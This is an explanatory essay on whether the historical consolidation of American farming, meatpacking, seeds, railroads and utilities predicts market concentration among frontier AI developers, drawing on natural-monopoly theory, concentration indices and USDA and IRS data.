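# Does the Consolidation of Farming, Railroads and Electricity Predict Concentration in Advanced AI?

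## What would it mean for past industries to predict concentration in AI?

Between the late nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, machinery and large-scale production changed who owned several American industries. Farms became larger and much fewer. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, which compares earlier infrastructure booms with the present one, reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage by the early 1900s. Regional monopolies came to supply most electricity, and AT&T ran most of the telephone network until the 1980s.

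Many people expect advanced AI to consolidate in the same way. By advanced AI they mostly mean general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Models at or near the best capability of their day are called frontier models. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it until its internal numbers, or parameters, take useful values. Training is expensive, but the finished model can answer each question cheaply. Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", and *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, starts from that remark. The number of suppliers matters to everyone else because forecasts of AI's productivity gains assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools,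 according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026).

### The inference and its two versions

The argument that AI will concentrate as past industries did starts with automation. When a machine replaces workers, the owner trades wages, which rise and fall with output, for the price of the machine, which the owner pays whether sales are good or bad. Owners then try to produce as much as possible to spread that price over more output. The largest can sell most cheaply, so smaller ones close or sell out until a few remain. Frontier AI seems to fit the pattern, since a developer pays a great deal to train a model before selling anything and very little for each answer afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, argues that a few companies will probably dominate AI because upfront investment is large and each query costs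 little, so the average cost per user falls as users multiply. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, are more guarded. They find economies of scale that "may" push the market toward concentration, and fierce competition among the leading developers in the meantime.

Any of these steps could fail. Some machines lower the cost of entry, as the electric motor did for workshops that could not afford a steam engine. Large firms can also become inefficient, and customers sometimes pay more for a different product.

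The conclusion also has two versions, and people often switch between them: that few firms will make frontier models, and that few firms will dominate the industries that use those models, such as retailing, medicine or freight. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues for the second, because an AI system can serve many more customers at little extra cost, so industries that use AI intensively tend toward greater concentration. Its most striking example is Medvi, a telehealth startup reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with two employees. The paper calls such cases exceptional. They are also evidence against concentration, since a market that two people can enter and supply on that scale does not sound closed to newcomers.

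Either version could hold without the other. Electricity had few producers and many users. Utilities were regional monopolies, but they sold power by the kilowatt-hour to factories of every sort and, as Kshirsagar points out, could not take a share of what the factories did with it. *A plausible AI economic scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reverse, in which everyone has access to superhuman models but a few "superstar firms" still run transport or healthcare across whole regions, much as anyone can open an online shop while most shoppers go to Amazon. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes both mechanisms in its high-concentration future, where training costs favour the firms with the biggest budgets and large companies also use AI to coordinate themselves better. In its other future, freely available models give small businesses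 technology they could not otherwise afford.

Some theory addresses when the second version should hold. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which machines can run firms. What happens as the market grows depends on a scale parameter for the machines. If it is below 1, a firm that keeps its unit cost under any fixed limit cannot grow past a certain size, however large the market becomes. If it is above 1, output concentrates in very large firms, and the human labour they need shrinks toward zero relative to their scale. A theorem of this kind cannot establish which side of 1 real industries will fall on, but it shows that cheap machine labour is compatible with either outcome, which people making the usual inference tend to overlook.

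### Consolidation and concentration

Consolidation is a shift of production to larger farms or firms, while concentration describes a market in which a few sellers or buyers hold most of the trade. If 10,000 equal farms consolidated into 1,000, each ten times the size, the four largest would still sell only 0.4 percent of the crop. American farming consolidated in roughly this way, and concerns about concentration there are mostly about the companies that farmers buy from and sell to. *Concentration and competition in U.S. agribusiness* by MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023) examines those companies.

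A market can also become concentrated without consolidation. Suppose ten equal firms share a market, demand falls by 60 percent, and six of them close. The four survivors are no bigger than before, but they now have the whole market. Health Data Management's *Why the AI revolution breaks all the old rules about consolidation* describes the usual arc, in which hundreds of railroads merged into a few networks. Frontier AI fits neither pattern, because it had only a handful of makers from the start. If anything, it moved away from concentration early on, when newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

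Economists usually measure concentration in one of two ways. The four-firm ratio, or CR4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms, and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Any market with four sellers has a CR4 of 100 percent, but its HHI depends on their relative sizes. The HHI is 2,500 (4 × 25²) if the four are equal, and 7,300 (85² + 3 × 5²) if one holds 85 percent and the others 5 percent each. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at an HHI of 1,800.

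Both measures depend on how the market is defined, which is disputed for AI. Suppose the four firms above make all the frontier models, frontier models account for half of all spending on general-purpose models, and fifty small developers each hold 1 percent of the total. If all general-purpose models count as one market, the four firms' shares fall to 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and the HHI drops from 3,000 to 800 even though no firm has changed. The right figure depends on whether customers regard the cheaper models as substitutes for the best ones.

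### Fixed costs, efficient scale and natural monopoly

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output rises, and minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a firm reaches its lowest average cost. A ping-pong ball factory, an example from Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), shows how these are related. In a version with hypothetical numbers, the factory costs $1 million a year whether or not it makes anything, each ball adds one cent, and capacity is 100 million balls a year.

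| Balls per year | Fixed cost | Cost of the balls | Total cost | Average per ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million | 11 cents |
| 50 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | 3 cents |
| 100 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | 2 cents |
| 200 million (two factories) | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | 2 cents |

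The minimum efficient scale is 100 million balls. A firm that sells a tenth of that has costs per ball more than five times as high and will not last against one that runs its factory at full capacity.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the market is a natural monopoly when C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) for every way of splitting Q into Q1 and Q2 between two firms. Suppose the world wants 100 million balls, and a firm that makes them has a fixed cost of $1 million and a marginal cost of one cent per ball. One firm can make them all for $2 million, while two firms making half each would spend $3 million in total. A second firm would also be foolish to enter, because unless the two colluded, competition would drive the price down to one cent and neither would recover its fixed cost.

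Now suppose the world wants a billion balls. Making them takes ten factories, which cost $20 million in total whether one firm owns all ten or ten firms own one each, so the condition for natural monopoly fails. Each factory's fixed cost is the same as before, but efficient scale is now a tenth of the market instead of all of it. High fixed costs alone therefore do little to show that an industry is a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib name airlines and power plants as industries that look like natural monopolies because of their high fixed costs but turned out not to be. Arguments about AI often skip the comparison of efficient scale with market size. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, for instance, argues that as long as fixed costs are high, new entrants cannot match the prices of firms that have reached minimum efficient scale. That is true of entrants that stay small, but an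 entrant that can reach efficient scale with a tenth of the market can match those prices.

A factory is an imperfect comparison for a model, though, and the difference strengthens the case for concentration. One factory can't supply the world because its capacity is limited. A trained model has no such limit, since its owner can copy the parameters onto as many chips as it can rent. Two developers who serve the same customers pay for training twice, however big the market gets, so the cost condition, read strictly, always holds. But it would also hold for nearly all software, even trivial programs, which suggests that the strict condition is not a useful test here.

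How much the duplication adds to the industry's total cost matters more. If training costs 100 and answering everyone's queries costs 500, a second developer raises the total by about a sixth, from 600 to 700. If answering the queries costs only 10, a second developer nearly doubles the total, from 110 to 210. Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on this ratio, and argue that the cost of training, though huge in dollars, is small relative to the demand for powerful AI. The law professor Tejas Narechania, their chief opponent on this point, had conceded that developing software may seem trivial next to building a power plant and a grid.

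Their ratio is the right measure under two conditions. Training budgets must grow more slowly than the market, and developers choose their own budgets. Customers must also see enough difference between rival models to keep prices above the cost of answering a query, or the developers will end up like the two ball-makers.

### The AI supply chain

AI models are one layer of a supply chain that Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide into four: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, when someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application passes the request to a model (GPT-4 at the time of writing), which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Within the model layer, some firms collect and clean data, some train models, and some provide access,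 either through an interface that lets outside programs query a model its owner keeps private, or through a hub from which anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes chip production as highly concentrated among firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, whose machines print the circuits, and lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant cloud providers.

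A firm, or a tied group of firms, is vertically integrated if it operates at several layers, as Google does by designing chips, running a cloud, training models and selling applications. Goldstein and Salib deliberately limit their analysis to the market for models and acknowledge that this leaves out the possible effects of integration. Even if they are right about models, a few firms could still control the layers above or below, and a model developer with many rivals may have to rent its computers from one of them.

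### Shared causes and mere resemblance

Railroad history can support very different forecasts about AI. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a railroad-style bust could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws on the same history but predicts that AI will have several providers and near-commodity prices, with most of the value going to users. Both forecasts have a historical basis, since railroads went bankrupt and merged, and farmers who shipped by rail kept much of the gain.

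Sitaraman writes that courts and legislatures used something like "family resemblance", rather than a checklist, to decide which businesses to regulate as public utilities. These came to include railroads, electricity, banks, grain elevators and horseshoeing blacksmiths. Resemblance may be a sensible way to decide who owes the public fair service, but it would not let anyone predict the number of blacksmiths from the number of railroads.

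A past industry is evidence about concentration in AI when a cause of its concentration also operates in AI, at a similar strength. Causes with the same name can work differently. Telephones and chatbots can both have network effects, meaning that the service gets better as more people use it. Telephones became more useful as more people had them because there were more people to call. For chatbots, the claim is that more users supply more training data, which makes a better model, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this loop still matters much, now that developers improve models largely by letting them practise on problems in virtual environments. We can't tell from the history of the telephone whether they are right.

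The usual choice of comparisons also biases forecasts toward concentration. People cite railroads, electricity and telephones because a few companies came to control them, and seldom mention industries that had heavy fixed costs but kept many competitors.

Kshirsagar compares causes one at a time, though he mainly asks who captures the gains from a new infrastructure and only secondarily how many firms own it. Track laid in the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s, while he estimates that the chips that run AI have a useful life of one to three years. After a crash, a newcomer therefore could not buy a bankrupt rival's equipment cheaply and compete with it, and the companies with the cash to keep replacing their chips would pull ahead. But this year's leader also has to replace its chips within a few years to keep its lead, which no railroad had to do with its track. It is therefore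 unclear whether the short life of chips makes concentration more or less likely.

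## Why did farms grow larger while their suppliers and buyers became few?

American farming consolidated without becoming concentrated. The country still has almost 1.9 million farms, and even a very large one sells a tiny fraction of national output. By contrast, two firms sell about 70 percent of the country's corn seed, and four meatpackers slaughter 85 percent of its steers and heifers. Farms, seed companies and meatpackers all adopted new technology over the same decades, so comparing them should help show when scale leads to concentration.

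### Measuring farm size

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counts as a farm any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of farm products a year, a threshold unchanged since 1974. This includes many hobby farms and smallholdings, which pull down the averages. In 2015 the median farm took in $11,000 and the mean farm about $166,000. Commercial farmers often find such figures unbelievable, according to *Three Decades of Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture* (MacDonald, Hoppe and Newton, 2018). The three USDA economists prefer the midpoint, the size at which half of all production (or land, or animals) is on larger farms and half on smaller ones. The midpoint in 2015 was just over $1 million.

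Cropland shifted to larger farms between 1987 and 2012, though the mean cropland per farm rose only from 241 acres to 251. The midpoint, the size at which half of all cropland is on larger farms and half on smaller ones, rose from 650 acres to 1,201. The number of farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland nearly doubled, and the number with 100 to 999 acres fell by almost half. But farms with fewer than 50 acres became more numerous, which held the mean down.

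Midpoints for individual products mostly rose even faster. The corn figures below come from MacDonald and Hoppe (2018), *Examining Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture*, a shorter account of the same research. The other figures come from the full study.

| Product | Midpoint in 1987 | Midpoint in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn (acres harvested) | 200 | 600 |
| Carrots (acres harvested) | 350 | 1,053 |
| Strawberries (acres harvested) | 24 | 180 |
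| Milk cows (herd) | 80 | 900 |
| Hogs (sold or moved on in a year) | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| Laying hens (flock) | 117,839 | 925,975 |
| Beef cows (herd) | 89 | 110 |

The midpoint rose in 53 of the 55 crops that MacDonald and colleagues tracked, all except lemons and cantaloupes, and it at least doubled in 40 of them. Some of the increase came from specialisation. Farms that grew no more than two crops produced 37 percent of the corn in 1996 and 57 percent in 2015. A farmer who dropped wheat to plant more corn would have raised the corn midpoint without farming any more land. Switching crops does not affect the cropland midpoint, which nearly doubled.

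Consolidation seemed to slow after 2007, but more recent figures suggest that it has continued. *Key Insights from the 2022 Census of Agriculture*, by Combs, Harris and colleagues, reports that the number of farms fell by about 142,000 between 2017 and 2022, to 1.9 million, while the average farm grew by 5 percent to 463 acres. About 105,000 farms, less than 6 percent of the total, had sales above $1 million. Farms of that size made 78 percent of all sales, up from 69 percent in 2017. Part of that increase is inflation. Near-record prices helped raise the value of farm output by almost 40 percent in those five years, and must have pushed many farms past $1 million without any change in what they grew. Inflation doesn't distort acreage, which also became more concentrated. Farms of 2,000 acres or more held 61 percent of farmland in 2022, up from 52 percent in 2002, according to the Johns Hopkins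 Center for a Livable Future's *Farmland Consolidation* (2026). The steepest losses were among farms of 50 to 499 acres.

*America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) summarises USDA's annual farm survey for 2024. Of the 1.87 million farms, 5 percent were family farms that took in $1 million or more, and they produced half of all output by value. Small family farms, which take in less than $350,000, were 86 percent of farms and produced 17 percent of output. The 8,788 family farms that took in at least $5 million each together produced a fifth of the total. Each of these produced about 0.002 percent of national output on average, so four farms of that average size would produce about 0.01 percent.

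These figures understate the size of some farming businesses, because USDA counts operations that keep separate records as separate farms even if one company owns them all. Black Gold Farms, for instance, grows potatoes and other crops on 20,000 acres across 11 farms in nine states. Such companies matter in potatoes, poultry and a few other products, but farming as a whole, with 1.9 million farms, is still far from concentrated.

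### How one family came to run more

New farm technology mainly saved labour, and MacDonald and colleagues consider it the largest cause of consolidation. Larger and faster tractors, planters, sprayers and combine harvesters cut the time needed to farm each acre. Seed companies then developed crops that survive weedkiller, so a farmer could spray a whole field instead of turning the soil to kill weeds. This helped spread no-till farming, which leaves the soil unploughed and requires fewer tractor passes. Satellite guidance later made long days in the cab less tiring.

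A farmer who has saved all that time needs more land to make use of it, and often rents or buys the fields of a retiring neighbour. Spreading the cost of the same equipment over more acres also lets the farm pay more for the next piece of land. Precision equipment, such as sprayers that vary the dose across a field, strengthens this effect because it has a high fixed cost, and larger farms are much more likely to buy it.

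Livestock producers saved labour by moving animals indoors, with poultry and hogs in climate-controlled buildings and dairy cows in open-sided barns. Breeding, feeding and disease control improved at the same time. The work became regular enough for one farmer to manage far more animals, and firms could run or supply many farms at once by copying the same routine from farm to farm. Livestock farms grew in bursts, unlike crop farms, which grew steadily. The midpoint for hog farms rose ninefold in the ten years after 1987, while chicken farms had done most of their growing in earlier decades.

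Dairy has one of the clearest cost gaps between large and small herds. With a large rotary milking parlour, a turning platform that carries the cows past the milkers, a crew of four or five can milk 2,500 to 3,000 cows three times a day, or at least 500 cows per worker. A farm with 80 cows, the midpoint herd of 1987, is too small to make full use of such a parlour, so its milk costs more per gallon to produce. Dairy was also the one livestock industry that kept consolidating quickly after 2007. By 2024 small family farms produced only 4 percent of the country's dairy output by value, and large-scale family farms 73 percent, according to Lacy and colleagues. Robotic milkers, which serve about 70 cows each, may eventually narrow the cost gap for smaller herds.

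Beef farming supports this explanation, because the new technology had little to offer it and farms hardly consolidated. In 1987 the midpoint beef herd was slightly larger than the midpoint dairy herd. Over the next 25 years the midpoint dairy herd grew elevenfold, while the midpoint beef herd grew by about a quarter, and almost 728,000 farms still kept beef cows in 2012. Beef cows spend their lives grazing, often on dry western land where each animal needs many acres, so indoor barns and bigger harvesters don't save ranchers much work. Pasture and rangeland moved toward smaller holdings. The midpoint fell from 11,185 acres in 1982 to 6,969 in 2012, partly because large ranches sold plots for holiday and retirement homes.

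### Were subsidies the main cause?

Critics of American farm policy also point to subsidies. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future argues that these favour large, high-income farms and that the government designed many of its supports, including crop insurance, with such farms in mind. That would give larger farms more money to buy out smaller ones.

MacDonald and Hoppe compared products to test whether government programmes were the dominant cause of consolidation. USDA's commodity programmes, which support farmers when prices or revenues fall, go mainly to field crops such as corn, wheat and cotton. Consolidation should be concentrated in those crops if the programmes were the dominant cause, but midpoint farm sizes also rose in 19 of 20 fruit, nut and berry crops and in 19 of 20 vegetables and melons, and the largest increases were in livestock. Crop insurance also fits the timing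 poorly, because the government expanded it sharply only from the mid-1990s, when consolidation was already well under way.

The test is rough because corn and strawberries differ in much besides subsidies. It is still strong evidence against subsidies as the main cause, though they may have been a lesser one. Field crops consolidated a little more, with a median rise in midpoint acreage of 148 percent between 1987 and 2012, compared with 139 percent for vegetables and melons and 110 percent for fruit, nuts and berries.

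The division of government payments also gives the critics some support. In 2024 small family farms received 46 percent of all farm payments, far more than their 17 percent of output, mostly because land conservation payments go to them. But large-scale family farms received 46 percent of the payments that rise when prices or revenues fall. They also received much of the crop insurance money, with 45 percent of it going to those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million.

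Policy has done little to limit consolidation. Nearly all of the measures the Johns Hopkins Center lists are bills that have not become law, including one that would restrict corporate investment in farmland and several that would make insurance easier for small farms to get. In March 2026 USDA ended a programme meant to help farmers get access to land and markets, cancelling $300 million in contracts. American farms grew for decades without strong legal limits, yet hundreds of thousands of commercial farms remain, so the limit on consolidation seems to come from the economics of farming.

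### Why farming stopped far short of a few firms

One reason is that a family business of fairly modest size can capture most of the economies of scale in agriculture, as MacDonald and Hoppe conclude. In 2015, farms that took in less than $350,000 needed 2.73 full-time workers for every $100,000 of income. Farms between $350,000 and $1 million needed 0.62, those between $1 million and $5 million needed 0.48, and those above $5 million needed 0.47. Almost all of the labour saving comes before a farm reaches the largest class. The comparison probably understates how much labour size can save within a single crop, because the largest farms grow more fruit and vegetables, which take many workers.

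Profits are harder to reconcile with this account. From 1996 to 2015, farms above $5 million earned a higher return on their assets each year than every smaller class, with one exception in 1996. MacDonald and colleagues take this as a strong incentive for farms to keep growing. But the largest farms rent nearly two-thirds of their land, which keeps their assets low and makes the return look higher than it would if they owned it all. They also specialise in different products from smaller farms. Even if larger size does keep lowering costs past $5 million, farms would have to grow enormously before any of them held a noticeable share of the market. If the country's 390 million acres of cropland consisted entirely of farms at the 2012 midpoint of 1,201 acres, there would be about 325,000 farms. Farms ten times that size would still number over 30,000.

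Farming also rewards knowledge specific to each place. Soil, pests and weather differ from one field to the next, and farmers often have to act quickly when the weather changes. A family that lives on the land and owns the business has the information and the motive to do that, while a company with farms in thirty states would need managers in each place who cared as much. Family farms still produced about 86 percent of output in 2024, and the family share of million-dollar farms hardly changed between 1996 and 2015.

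Renting land makes large-scale farming affordable for families. At 2017 prices, the land for a 1,500-acre grain farm in Illinois would have cost over $11 million, and the buildings and equipment perhaps another $1 million. If farmers had to own everything, only wealthy companies could have reached efficient scale. Among farms with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, 87 percent rent land, often from retired farmers or their relatives, and about half of the land they operate is rented. Many also hire contractors, who bring their own machines, for jobs such as spraying and harvesting. Renting makes consolidation easier because farms can grow without buying land, and it lets many families expand at the same time.

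Chicken farming is a partial exception. Many of its farms look small and independent, but about 20 processors own the birds, supply the feed, and pay farmers to raise them. A few companies can therefore make most of the important decisions in an industry with thousands of producers.

### The packers

Economists have studied competition among these companies for nearly a century, as Bolotova, Chandio and Crespi (2026) note in *Concentration, Consolidation, and Foreign Ownership in US Agribusiness*. In *Big Ag's Deep Roots*, Clapp (2025) traces concentration in farm machinery, fertiliser, seeds and pesticides back to the late nineteenth century and attributes it to a mixture of markets, technology and policy. That mixture differs from one industry to another. Concentration varies even within meatpacking, as shown by the four-firm ratios that MacDonald and colleagues collected for their 2023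 study of agribusiness.

| Share of animals processed by the four largest firms (percent) | 1980 | 1995 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 36 | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| Hogs | 34 | 46 | 65 | 67 |
| Chickens raised for meat | no data | 50 | 51 | 53 |

MacDonald and a co-author knew of no mature American industry that had concentrated as much in so short a time as beef packing did between 1980 and 1995. The main cause was a move to larger plants. In 1977 most steer and heifer slaughter took place in plants that handled fewer than 250,000 animals a year, and no plant handled more than a million. Packers could process each animal more cheaply in a much larger plant if enough cattle arrived to keep it full. They also cut wages sharply at their large plants, which had been paying more than small ones. By 1997 plants that handled a million or more animals a year accounted for 63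 percent of slaughter, and smaller plants with higher costs closed.

Chicken processors also built much larger plants, but the four largest firms' market share has barely changed since 1995. Demand for chicken grew faster than demand for beef. Americans ate about three times as much chicken per person in 2019 as in 1966, and output rose from 6.4 billion pounds to 43.4 billion, so the market had room for many large plants. Beef consumption per person peaked in 1976 and then fell, so each new giant plant displaced several smaller ones. Efficient plant size grew in both industries, and the number of firms depended on how fast the market grew.

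The big beef packers grew mostly by building and expanding plants, and mergers played a small part. In the most prominent merger, Cargill, the second-largest packer, bought Spencer Beef, the third-largest, in the 1980s. That added less than 5 percentage points to the four largest packers' combined share, which rose by almost 50 points. All the plants that changed hands during the years of consolidation accounted for less than 7 percent of production.

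That limits how much of the concentration can be blamed on looser merger policy. The 1968 federal merger guidelines put great weight on concentration. Later revisions, including those of 1982, 1992 and 2010, reduced that emphasis and raised the level of concentration at which officials would worry. The Justice Department let the Cargill purchase go ahead, and the Supreme Court rejected a rival's lawsuit against it in 1986. In 2008 the department opposed a merger between the third- and fourth-largest beef packers, and the buyer withdrew. Stricter enforcement might have kept one or two more firms in the business, but it would not have stopped packers from building bigger plants.

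### The seed companies

Concentration in seeds had more to do with research and the law. Until 1970 public institutions did most crop breeding, and farmers could save part of each harvest to plant the next year, which left private breeders little to sell. Hybrid corn was the exception because its seed does not breed true, so farmers have to buy more every season, and companies could keep the parent plants secret. In 1970 Congress gave breeders limited rights over new varieties. In the 1980s courts and patent officials went much further by allowing patents on biotechnology and on genes inserted into crops, and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that patents could cover whole crop varieties. Farmers may not save patented seed, and rival breeders need a licence to use it.

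Genetically modified seed then gave companies something worth patenting. Developing it was expensive and risky, and a company with a valuable gene needed good varieties to put it in and a sales network to reach farmers. Companies with one of these assets bought companies that had the others. By 2009, crops with genes that Monsanto owned or licensed grew on 95 percent of American soybean acres and 81 percent of corn acres. MacDonald and colleagues report that the four largest sellers of corn seed had about 57 percent of sales in 2000–03 and 83 percent in 2012–15. In soybean seed, the share of the four largest rose from about 47 to 76 percent.

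These figures contrast with those for chicken. Annual sales of corn seed quadrupled between those two periods, from about $2.1 billion to $8.4 billion. If the efficient scale had been fixed, that growth would have made room for more firms. Instead, the leading seed firms put the extra revenue into research. The seven largest raised their spending on crop research from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014, which was about 10 percent of their sales throughout. A newcomer had to match their increasingly expensive research as well as their products. Economists call this an endogenous sunk cost, meaning unrecoverable spending on quality that firms choose to raise as their market grows.

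Strong patents and expensive genetic research arrived together, so it is difficult to say how much patents mattered compared with research costs. Wheat is a useful comparison because breeders do not widely sell genetically modified varieties in the United States and many farmers still save their own seed. Universities and other public bodies also obtained 439 of the 1,049 certificates protecting new wheat varieties between 2001 and 2021, compared with 12 of 1,709 for corn. Concentration is probably lower in wheat seed, although there is little public information on its market shares.

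Mergers mattered more in seeds than in meat. Between 2015 and 2018 Dow Chemical merged with DuPont, ChemChina bought Syngenta, and Bayer bought Monsanto, which turned six large seed and pesticide companies into four. Antitrust agencies allowed the deals after the companies sold some of their businesses. Bayer had to sell its soybean, canola, vegetable and American cotton seed businesses, and the German company BASF became a rival by buying them.

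High concentration did not always protect the leading companies. Four companies sell about 94 percent of American cotton seed, but Americot grew from almost no share in the early 2000s to 27 percent by 2018–20.

### What concentration did to prices

Seed prices rose by an average of 270 percent between 1990 and 2020, and by 463 percent for the mainly genetically modified crops, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56 percent. Sellers' market power is not the only possible cause, because the seed also improved, raising yields and saving farmers money on insecticide, fuel and labour. One estimate that MacDonald and colleagues cite put the value of the modified genes in corn and soybeans at over $5 billion a year, of which farmers kept 44 percent and seed companies 56 percent, so farmers still gained overall. An OECD study in 2018 found no significant link between concentration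 and field-crop seed prices across countries. Patents probably explain more of the price rise than the number of sellers does, since a patent would let a company charge a premium even with many rivals.

When Bayer proposed to buy Monsanto, the Justice Department objected that carrot, cucumber, onion, tomato and watermelon seed each had only a few suppliers, with both companies among the leaders. The department argued that the merged firm could raise prices and would have less reason to develop better varieties, and Bayer had to sell its whole vegetable seed business. The sale preserved a competitor, so nobody can observe how much prices would have risen without it.

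Before 2010, most studies found that packers paid between 0 and 4 percent less for cattle than they would have in a competitive market, which is surprisingly little for such a concentrated industry. Large plants are expensive to leave half empty, so packers with spare capacity bid aggressively for cattle. The studies also concluded that cheaper processing had lowered beef prices and raised demand for cattle, which probably helped ranchers more than weaker competition hurt them.

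Packers later bid less aggressively for cattle, even though the four-firm ratio did not change. The gap between what they paid for cattle and what they charged for beef doubled between 2015 and 2019, while their workers' hourly wages rose by only about 16 percent. The US Government Accountability Office found that cattle prices in 2013–16 were 9 percent lower in counties with relatively high concentration than in those with relatively low concentration. Several plants had closed in the 2000s, and cattle numbers then recovered, so by the late 2010s packers no longer had to compete for animals to fill their plants. An earlier study had found the same pattern over the cattle cycle, with cattle prices about 20 percent below the competitive level when plants were close to full. Packers could therefore bid fiercely in one decade and weakly in another at the same four-firm ratio, depending on how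 much spare capacity they had.

Higher margins have also attracted newcomers. Ranchers and cattle feeders have backed five new beef plants, which together would add about as much capacity as one large existing plant. All five are small, so they will probably have higher costs than the established packers. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Competition* treats such entry as a possible source of renewed competition.

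Farmers also depend on nearby buyers, because cattle and chickens lose value on long journeys. Over half of chicken farmers have only one or two processors within reach. Farmers with only one earn 7 to 8 percent less for their work than farmers with four or more.

### Farms, seed companies and AI developers

A frontier AI developer's costs resemble a seed company's much more than a farm's. Each farm has to work its own land with its own labour and machines, while a seed company pays for its research once and then multiplies the seed for all its customers, much as a developer trains a model once and copies the parameters. Seed companies and AI developers can also spend more on research as their revenue grows. If AI follows that pattern, a larger market for models will fund larger training budgets without necessarily supporting more developers.

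Farms are a better comparison for the businesses that use AI. Like corn growers, these businesses may stay numerous while buying an essential input from a few companies. Farmers received 44 percent of the gains from modified seed and the sellers received 56 percent, which gives some idea of how AI users and suppliers might divide the gains.

Seeds and AI models differ most in legal protection. A patent lets a seed company stop farmers from replanting its seed and rivals from breeding with it. AI developers have much less control over what rivals learn from a finished model, and some release their models' weights. If rivals can reproduce a frontier model cheaply, the market for models might come to resemble the one for wheat seed, where many farmers save their own and public breeders still supply much of the rest. If they can't, the closer precedent is corn seed, most of which is sold by a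 few companies.

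## Does automation make industries more concentrated?

Large companies' share of most industries has grown for at least a century, and new technology seems to be a major reason. But their growth has not always left customers with fewer sellers. Research on robots suggests that automation favours large firms while it is expensive and may help smaller ones once it becomes very cheap.

### A century of larger companies

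Since 1918 the US Internal Revenue Service has published yearly tables that group corporations by size. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of these tables, newly digitised, to estimate how much the largest corporations own and sell. The top 1 percent by assets owned 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931, when that series begins, and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period. Sales are less concentrated. The top 1 percent by sales made 60 percent of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80 percent in 2018.

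The table shows the average share of each sector's corporate assets that its largest 1 percent of corporations owned.

| Sector (percent of assets) | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67 | 85 | 95 |
| Services | 46 | 57 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49 | 54 | 86 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 31 | 47 |

The largest manufacturers made most of their gains before the 1970s, and the largest service and retail companies made theirs afterwards. Agriculture has the lowest share, and even that figure leaves out most farms because they are not corporations.

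Other rich countries followed a similar path. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (*Business Concentration around the World*, 2026) found that the largest firms' shares rose in market economies across four continents. In the six countries with long sales records, including Germany, France and the United States, they estimate that the top 1 percent of firms' share of sales rose from around 50 percent in the 1950s to around 80 percent in the 2010s. A change in American antitrust policy could not explain a trend this widespread.

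However, these shares are a poor guide to competition in any single market. The number of American corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000, in industries from banking to steel. Even if 58,000 companies own nearly everything, each market could still have dozens of competitors.

National shares can rise even while local markets become more competitive. The largest restaurant companies' national share began to rise around the 1960s, as chains spread. When a chain opens in a town with three diners, its national share goes up and the town has four restaurants. If two of the diners then close, the town has fewer restaurants than before, but the national figures barely change. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), an earlier version of the same study, cites research suggesting that concentration in the markets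 for particular products and places has not risen in recent decades. The century of data is therefore better evidence of consolidation than of concentration.

The 2022 version also tests possible causes, which the 2024 article leaves open. The largest firms' share of an industry rose most when more of the industry's investment went into research and information technology. Large firms might report such spending more fully, so Kwon and colleagues also looked at patents. Industries with more breakthrough patents saw larger rises, while the total number of patents made no difference. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, adds that the largest firms had higher shares in industries with higher fixed operating costs. The number of federal antitrust cases was not significantly related to the trend.

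Industries where the largest firms gained more also increased their output faster. This fits economies of scale better than market power, because firms that gain market power usually restrict output to raise prices. But all these results are correlations, and research spending pays for new products as well as machines that replace workers.

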